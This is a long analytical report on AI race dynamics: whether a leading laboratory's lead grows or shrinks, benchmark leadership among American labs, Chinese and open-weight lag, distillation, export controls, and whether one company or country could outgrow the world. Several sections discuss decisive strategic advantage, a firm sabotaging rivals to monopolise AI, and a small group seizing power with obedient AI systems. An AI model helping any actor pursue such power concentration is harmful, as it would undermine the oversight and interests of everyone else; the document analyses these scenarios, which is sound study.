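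A leader might bring about the second outcome by keeping its best model for its own researchers. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff were already using models that customers and rivals did not have. But a rival can build its own agents, and it can catch up faster if it learns which methods work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one reason for removing so much from METR's report was that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster.

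## The race among AI laboratories: do leads grow or shrink?

Whether a laboratory can turn a small lead into a decisive one depends largely on how many of its discoveries its rivals can also use. Kokotajlo built a simple model of this in 2019 and concluded that one project could well pull far ahead. He later found a mistake in the model, and correcting it pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion. The record since then is mixed. The lead has passed back and forth between American companies, but the best Chinese models have stayed roughly half a year behind the best American ones even as progress has sped up.

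### Kokotajlo's model and his mistake

In Kokotajlo's model, several projects discover ideas, and each decides which to publish and which to keep secret. A project can use its own secret ideas and everything that anyone has published. To stay ahead, the leader only needs to keep more ideas secret than any single rival does. Hanson's premise is that the leader must innovate faster than all its rivals combined, but in this model the rivals can't use each other's secrets. If ideas also help projects find more ideas, the gap between first and second keeps growing.

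Kokotajlo thought a project might keep its secrets long enough. Leaks and spying depend on people, so he expected them to increase only slightly even if innovation became 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The project could also live on investors' money for years, as DeepMind was then doing while it lost about a billion dollars a year. He imagined the leading companies becoming secretive early on, with the leader a year ahead. Leaks might cut that lead to six months, but that would still equal 5 to 50 years of progress at the old pace. He put the chance of one project becoming able to take over the world at 30% or more.

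Rivals might respond by pooling their secrets. Kokotajlo doubted they could, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, and arranging that across companies is harder than organizing a trade embargo. A coalition that managed it would in effect be another project, and might itself pull ahead.

He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader holds 300 ideas that nobody else has, and the rest of the field finds 100 a year. The others need three years to reach the leader's present position. If AI then makes everyone's research ten times as fast, the field finds 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hold 3,000 such ideas.

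Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Projects that keep all their ideas secret behave like this. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly, and the second car covers it in far less than three seconds because both cars are now going much faster.

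Everyone can use published research, so whether the leader pulls further ahead depends on how much of all progress it makes by itself. Suppose the field publishes 1,000 ideas a year, and the leader starts with 300 secret ideas and finds another 100 a year. It would need 27 years to rebuild its three-year lead, which equals 3,000 ideas at the field's pace. If it found 1,000 a year in secret, or half of all progress, it would need less than three years.

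The leader is still as far ahead in ability as before the speedup, but no further, and Kokotajlo's argument depended on a lead worth about 30 years of ordinary progress. A company that makes only a small part of the world's progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through such a speedup as to stretch a three-year lead into 30 years during the twentieth century. He still thought a takeover was probably more likely than in the past, because leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research.

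Many people in the industry expect leads to grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine, which holds that once AI does nearly all AI research, even a small lead becomes impossible to close. This corresponds to the example of the two cars without wind, where the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind unless the first has a better engine. For a laboratory, a better engine could mean more chips.

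An Anthropic pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote made the bolder prediction that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those cycles have just begun, but so far several companies have stayed close to the front.

### Who has been in front

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's list of record holders and Epoch AI's table of scores, the top position moved to another company at least six times in the year from March 2025:

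| New leader | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.7 |

Google lost the top position within a month each time. Some of these changes may be noise, since the margins of error are about ten points wide and GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points. But that also means the companies were too close for the index to rank reliably.

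At the end of April 2026, the best widely available models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 159.4, 156.6 and 156.2. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the difference between first and third equaled less than three months of progress.

Anthropic may have pulled ahead after that. In April it gave selected customers a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated its score at 161. Anthropic's scores had been rising by 25 points a year with that model included and 18 without it, compared with 14 for OpenAI. In November Anthropic again had a top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2. A steeper trend over a few releases is weak evidence, though, because one strong model from a rival could reverse it.

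### Open-weight and Chinese models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the numbers a company sets by training it, are public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In skills that matter for hacking and computer security, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the lag in those skills was four to seven months and narrowing, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

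Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe the gap as moving in cycles, widening when a closed laboratory makes an advance and narrowing as others reproduce it.

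Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that every model to set a record on its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the leading models, level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

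Moonshot, a Beijing company, narrowed the gap in July with Kimi K3. The model was one to two months behind on an index that gives a lot of weight to short coding and agent tasks, but scaling01 estimated a lag of four to five months on Epoch AI's broader index. Both figures measure the time since an American model first reached Kimi K3's level. A Chinese model may take longer to match the best American model of the day. scaling01 extended the trends of individual Chinese companies and expected one to match Mythos Preview almost nine months after its release. The trend for China as a whole implied 11 months.

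The gap looks much smaller when reports express it as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, gave 2.7% in April. In *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence reported a fall from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October.

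These percentages are a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is, because scores bunch together on easy tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%.

By November the gap seemed to be growing again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, and says the lag may reach nine months. A December estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months, close to the long-run average.

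### Much more compute, but only half a year ahead

The gap between the United States and China is far larger in resources than in models. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Stanford puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as its Chinese competitors MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

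| Gap | Recent estimates | Is it widening? |
|---|---|---|
| Between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Less than 3 months in April 2026 | Perhaps, if Anthropic keeps its faster pace |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 3 months in 2025, 4 in 2026 | Slightly, if at all |
| Chinese models behind American ones | 8 months in April 2026, about 5 in July, 6.5 in December | No clear trend, though new US restrictions may widen it |
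| American and Chinese compute | 16 to 1 | Probably, as American companies build more data centers |
| Revenue of leading companies | About 10 to 1 | Unclear |

The lag in time has held steady, but the gap in ability has grown because progress has sped up. Epoch AI's top score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 3.5 points at the old rate and means about 8 at the new one.

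Chinese developers have stayed the same length of time behind the American companies while falling further behind in ability. One explanation is that they mostly follow the American companies and need about half a year to reproduce each advance, however large it is. Another is that more efficient methods have roughly offset a growing shortage of chips. In either case, sixteen times the compute has so far given the American companies a lead of about six months.

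### How advances spread

Publishing a method helps rivals catch up, and even the news that something works helps them. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

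But a rival that learns a method still has to train a model with it. If training takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them most of the research. Epoch AI adds that large laboratories also copy small ones, especially when the small ones publish their models, so copying doesn't necessarily favor the follower.

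Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, favors followers more clearly. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a smaller one this way, the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. A version about a twentieth the size of that smaller model scored only 28.9%, so there is a limit to how much a weak model can learn this way. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can let a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

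Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that American safeguards against distillation have since helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, which suggests the practice was saving Zhipu significant time. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design.

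Staff who change employers carry methods with them, as Samuel Slater did when he left a British cotton mill. This may matter among American laboratories, which often hire each other's researchers. It has moved less knowledge from the United States to China. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute. A few prominent researchers, including Moonshot's chief executive, have returned to China, but the overall flow still favors the United States.

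Stealing the weights would be the fastest way for a rival to catch up with the leader's current model, since the thief could run it immediately. But the thief would still lack the leader's data centers and would not know how to build the next model. The time saved would therefore depend on whether the stolen model was good enough at AI research to develop its own successor.

Selling access to a model spreads its abilities even if its design stays secret, because rivals can use the model to write code, run experiments and collect training data. The seller gets paid for this, so the choice resembles the one Hanson described between hoarding an innovation and selling it. Chinese companies have gone further and given away many of their models. In July 2026 they had the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of competing models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two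 as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter isn't typical of the market, since most people who use Claude, for example, do so elsewhere.

### What could close these channels

A laboratory can hide its methods, but if it sells a model, rivals can learn what the model can do. It can prevent this by keeping the model in-house. Public release dates can already make a company's lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before selected customers did and three and a half months before the company released Fable 5, a similar model, to the public.

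The hidden part of the lead may now be larger. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding models for safety would also stop rivals from distilling them. It wouldn't necessarily put one company ahead of the other, since both have such models.

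Hoarding might also cost less than Hanson expected. Most business tasks don't need the smartest model, so a company could sell its second-best model and save the best for its own research. But it would then have to compete with cheap Chinese models for ordinary work, and the income from that work pays for its chips. Kokotajlo answered that investors could cover the cost for several years.

Automated research could make secrets easier to keep. An AI system can't move to another company or tell a friend there about its work, and if AI does most of the research, fewer people may understand the methods well enough to take them elsewhere. But a theft could be more damaging, because someone who stole the AI system would have a copy of what does the research, while a departing employee remembers only part of what a laboratory knows.

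### Closed and open networks of laboratories

Secrecy may slow the whole field, including the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this with a number similar to Yudkowsky's *k*. The number measures how much an improvement speeds up later research relative to how much harder that research has become. As with *k*, gains grow from one development cycle to the next only if the number is above one, though ordinary research can still bring rapid progress when it is lower.

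A group of laboratories can pass this threshold even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose each unit of extra ability in one of two laboratories produces 0.7 units in the same laboratory in the next cycle and 0.4 in the other. Alone, each laboratory's gains would shrink by 30% per cycle. But if both start with one extra unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next cycle, and the gains keep growing. For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and calculates its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which gains eventually multiply each cycle, like the 1.1 here.

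Burtsev compares three networks. In the closed one, laboratories share little, and the leader is exactly at the threshold by itself. In the open one, every laboratory is below the threshold but they share a great deal. The third represents global competition, with more research effort but slower and less equal sharing between blocs. The model gives these times, counted from 2026, for the first laboratory to reach two levels of ability:

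| Network | Research effort | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1.0 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open | 0.8 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate these mechanisms, and nobody has yet measured the most important ones, so the dates are not forecasts and are less useful than the comparison between the networks. The open network reaches superintelligence first despite making the least effort, because each laboratory builds on the others' gains. In the closed network, progress is slower but the gaps between laboratories gradually widen. A company that wants to get ahead of its rivals may therefore have to accept slower progress of its own, unless its own feedback is much stronger than Burtsev assumes.

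### Governments step in

The US government has already intervened, even though no company has been more than months ahead. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June executive order had called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

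The US government took about a decade to break up AT&T after suing it in 1974, and Britain took a century to gain full control of the East India Company, but the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's best products very quickly. A company that pulls ahead in AI can therefore expect its government to notice and to have ways to stop its sales long before the company could resist by force.

Taking a model away from customers does not by itself prevent its maker from using it for research, and an arrangement that applies before release may not cover a model that the company doesn't plan to release. Strict rules on sales could even encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. To control the leader's progress, a government would have to inspect the laboratory's work or limit its supply of chips and electricity.

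The US government is also trying to hold back foreign competitors. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for certain overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes researcher Kyle Chan, who expects the rule to do the most harm to the large training runs behind flagship models, and safeguards against distillation to mainly slow the updates between them. Moonshot, which trains models on rented chips, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

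So government action may shorten one company's lead over its domestic rivals while lengthening its country's lead over other countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over China, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

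## Could one company or country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that stays half a year ahead in AI might try to produce more than the rest of the world without fighting anyone. In a 2025 analysis for Forethought that he calls speculative, Tom Davidson concluded that the leading country probably could do it, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A single company would find it harder, because it would have to multiply its factories and robots several hundredfold before a rival caught up in AI.

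### When a bigger economy grows faster

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. If two economies both grow at 3%, the one that starts 50% larger stays 50% larger.

Over longer periods, growth has sped up. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains this with a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, those ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. The loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could replace workers might restore it, because an economy could then use its extra output to build more AI workers.

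Davidson considers growth of more than 30% a year plausible this century but far from certain. Most economists don't expect this. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, though the survey didn't mention advanced AI.

In the 2025 analysis, Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

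Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after *t* years, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.001, with output measured in trillions of dollars a year, a $30 trillion economy starts out growing at 3% a year and a $20 trillion economy at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share of the total |
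|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 trillion | $20 trillion | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | $43 trillion | $25 trillion | 1.7 | 63% |
| 20 | $75 trillion | $33 trillion | 2.25 | 69% |
| 30 | $300 trillion | $50 trillion | 6 | 86% |
| 33 | $3,000 trillion | $59 trillion | 51 | 98% |

Four months later the larger economy's output would become infinite, so actual growth would have to level off before then. The smaller economy follows the same curve 16 years and 8 months later, so the gap in output widens while the delay stays constant, as it does for the second car on Kokotajlo's ramp.

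The leader therefore needs very fast growth to dominate. In Davidson's example, a country starts 50% larger than its rival, a lead of about 14 years at today's growth rate. If both economies eventually double every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead and produce 128 times as much as its rival.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

The table treats each country as if it grew by itself. Davidson's first objection is that countries that trade share in each other's growth, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another but not with it, their bloc would start three times as large and, by Davidson's equation, grow three times as fast. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Above that level it could refuse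 to trade and still pull ahead, and being able to refuse would also help it demand good terms.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could lift the United States or China above half of world output. But China starts from a fifth, and a threefold rise like Britain's would take it only to about 43%. By Davidson's rough figures, a group of allies made up of the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia already produces 50.5%, though it would lose that majority if even Australia left.

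The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, for instance, it would have to rediscover everything ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its former level. The United States would keep its share of world output, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, in which American output never falls but grows more slowly for a while.

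This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the United States had 55% of world output and its output fell by two-thirds while everyone else's fell by half, its share would drop to 45% and it would lose its majority. A leader would need to know in advance which side depended more on the other.

### Diffusion and the fear of setting a precedent

Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. The leader has to invent new technology, while other countries can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew quickly in the twentieth century. A government could try to prevent this, but its own companies would have an incentive to sell abroad. An American company that sells a robot abroad earns the full price, while the whole country loses some of its lead when foreign engineers learn how the robot works. The government would have to block many sales that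 make the country richer.

Much of the new industry might also be abroad from the start. AI can supply the thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build robots with German machines, and those robots then building more robots there. If several AI companies compete for German customers, the German firms may keep most of the profit. Banning such deals would cost the American companies a lot of revenue and leave the business to Chinese companies.

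He thinks a country as divided as the United States is unlikely to make the necessary effort by default. Excluding other democracies and making everyone poorer to dominate those countries would also offend many Americans. He sees two ways it might happen anyway. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. More probably, the United States and its allies might extend their restrictions on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a bloc led by China might do the same to the United States and its allies.

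The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent, similar to the one Bostrom thought would deter people from seizing power together. Davidson replies that the winners might be held together by a shared ideology, use AI to help them make binding promises, or just take the risk. The risk is smaller for a single country, since its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

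The precedent would be a bigger problem for the alliance. By Davidson's figures, the United States would produce almost exactly half of the alliance's output, so a little more growth would let it outgrow its partners. Japan and Germany would have good reason to want guarantees before they helped.

### Resources in space

Davidson also considers resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system could have a far larger economy than any country confined to this planet.

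Claiming space in proportion to output would not change any country's share, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. The others could catch up once technology reaches its limits, but not if the leader has already taken 90% of the solar system's resources. A country with a smaller lead might still take nearly everything if the first to arrive had a large advantage, but Davidson leaves that question open.

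### One company with a trillion dollars

In an appendix, Davidson finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Since AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, a company with this monopoly would control nearly all of the world's mental work.

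It would also need factories, machines and other physical capital. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. Even $1 trillion a year would buy very little of that, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. He generously assumes it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, it will have 2^9 = 512 times as much after nine months, or $512 trillion.

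The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Time to double | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

If capital doubled once a year, the company would own less than half a percent of the world's capital when its monopoly ended. To pass $400 trillion by then, it would have to start with about $240 trillion. These figures are based on everyone else's capital staying the same, although other firms would be trying to build robots too.

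The company might not need to match all $400 trillion, because much of the world's capital is of little use for making machines. But with exponential growth, the size of the target matters less than the doubling time. If only a quarter of the total mattered, the company would need two fewer doublings, saving two months at the fastest rate in the table and two years at the slowest.

Davidson first thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year when AI reached human level. He later decided that he should have considered how fast capital would double when the company lost its lead in AI. A rival that has just reached human level is still far behind a company whose AI has kept improving, and it catches up only when gains from better software run out. By then the company would have had longer to experiment with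 robots and much better AI to design them.

This made success more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it. He suggested that the most likely path to success involved a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and a robot population that doubles monthly at first and then faster. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

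### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) suggests that an economy could realistically double every year with existing technology, but not every month. It looks at an economy with robots controlled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Today, extra factories are of little use without workers to run them, and an economy can't manufacture more people, but robots would remove this limit.

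The calculation uses government tables that record what each industry buys from every other, such as the steel that goes into cars and the electricity that goes into steel. Binder combines them with figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. The result is the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the full version of the work, he adds realistic costs and delays one at a time:

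| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with round-the-clock shifts | Doubling time if machines never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 10 months | 6 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Also construction delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

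Robots matter little in this calculation. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of workers paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Factories, machine tools and power plants take much longer to reproduce themselves.

Today's economy would also need time to shift production from consumer goods to machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift for the United States. Machinery production could double within months, but energy production would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

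*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) studies the robots alone, assuming that ordinary engineers and workers build them. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world's current supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030.

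A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. A company whose capital doubled every month would have to build factories far faster than anyone does now. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out how robots could help make more robots, so their estimate is not an upper limit on what advanced AI could do.

Binder also estimates that, with better technology, a solar power system designed to be cheap and short-lived could double in ten days to a month. This suggests that energy wouldn't rule out Davidson's monthly doublings. But robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and Binder considers their limits harder to estimate.

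### What a head start is worth

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long a lead the United States would need. Suppose it begins with a quarter of world output and starts doubling first, while everyone else stands still until they join in at the same rate:

| Doubling time | Head start | American share of world output afterward |
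|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 32% |
| 1 year | 2 years | 57% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 96% |

If output doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of about 19 months to reach half of world output. Its present lead over Chinese AI developers is roughly half a year, which would be much too short. The same lead would be far more than enough if output doubled every month.

A leader might not need half of world output to win a war. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that twice a rival's output could put a leader 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. They also think authoritarian governments might be better placed for rapid industrial growth, so a country that wasn't first to human-level AI could still take the lead in industry.

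Higher output doesn't always come with better technology, though, and it doesn't guarantee control over a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. The leader would also need a way to stop nuclear retaliation, which better technology might eventually provide.

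### Kokotajlo: even a small country could do it

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson exaggerates how much the leading country's advantage would shrink as its technology spread to other countries. Suppose AI lets the leader develop technology at 100 times the normal pace. German engineers who buy one of its products and take it apart still work at human speed. They might need a year to copy it, and by then the leader would have made another century's worth of progress at the normal pace.

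Davidson replied that German engineers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as inventing. Kokotajlo answered that their AI would be worse. In his scenario, when the leader's research was moving 100 times as fast, the AI of a project six months behind would still be worse than the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow, but he thought other countries could still catch up if gains in AI software ran out while the industrial expansion had years to go.

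On this reasoning, Kokotajlo argues that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. He imagines Israel earning huge sums from software, drugs, films and consulting, and using the money to import minerals and materials for increasingly advanced robots and factories. At 100 times the normal pace of progress, a six-month lead would amount to a 50-year lead in military technology.

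He accepts that Israel is an unlikely leader. With perhaps 5% of the world's AI computing power, it would soon lose its lead to the United States, which has more than ten times as much. The example works only if Israel somehow has superintelligent AI and the United States still needs six months to get it.

A bigger weakness is that turning better designs into factories takes time. If production doubles only once a year, a six-month head start makes an economy about 1.4 times as large as its rival's. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to find much faster ways of building things. He puts the chance that it could go from planning to working nanotechnology in under three months at between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI could change manufacturing, which nobody has been able to test.

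### Suppliers, laws and tasks that resist automation

Davidson also objected that the leader in Kokotajlo's scenario would move faster with help from existing companies, which could demand a large share of the gains. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer and wait six months to work with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to help build rival machines. Davidson doubted that theft would be enough, since companies like ASML keep their secrets in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection. Copying its factories would take months even for a far more efficient builder. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that if the leader could sabotage every other AI project for years, ASML would have no other developer to wait for.

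They also disagreed about how much countries would gain from hosting foreign factories. Davidson noted that Germany could tax robots made in Germany, whoever designed them. Kokotajlo compared those robots to the mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies, which did not make the colonies as powerful as their rulers. But Britain controlled taxation in India because the East India Company had conquered India, whereas Germany would still have its own government and allies.

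Others doubt that better AI alone would transform the economy so abruptly. Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch AI to start a company that aims to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion." Britain also needed coal mines, ironworks, railways and foreign customers to make use of its enormous gain in mechanical power. If growth from AI depends on as many other changes, many firms and countries will make them and share in the gains.

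Some work may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that this would matter less than people think. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. By then AI might be able to do the last task too. Twentyfold growth would transform any country, but it is far less than the 400-fold growth Davidson's company needs.

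Laws could also slow the expansion, but Binder doubts they could stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and a country that refused robots would fall behind one that accepted them. This makes rapid growth more likely to happen somewhere, but also more likely to spread. Any government that saw a neighbor's factories doubling every year would have a strong reason to build its own.
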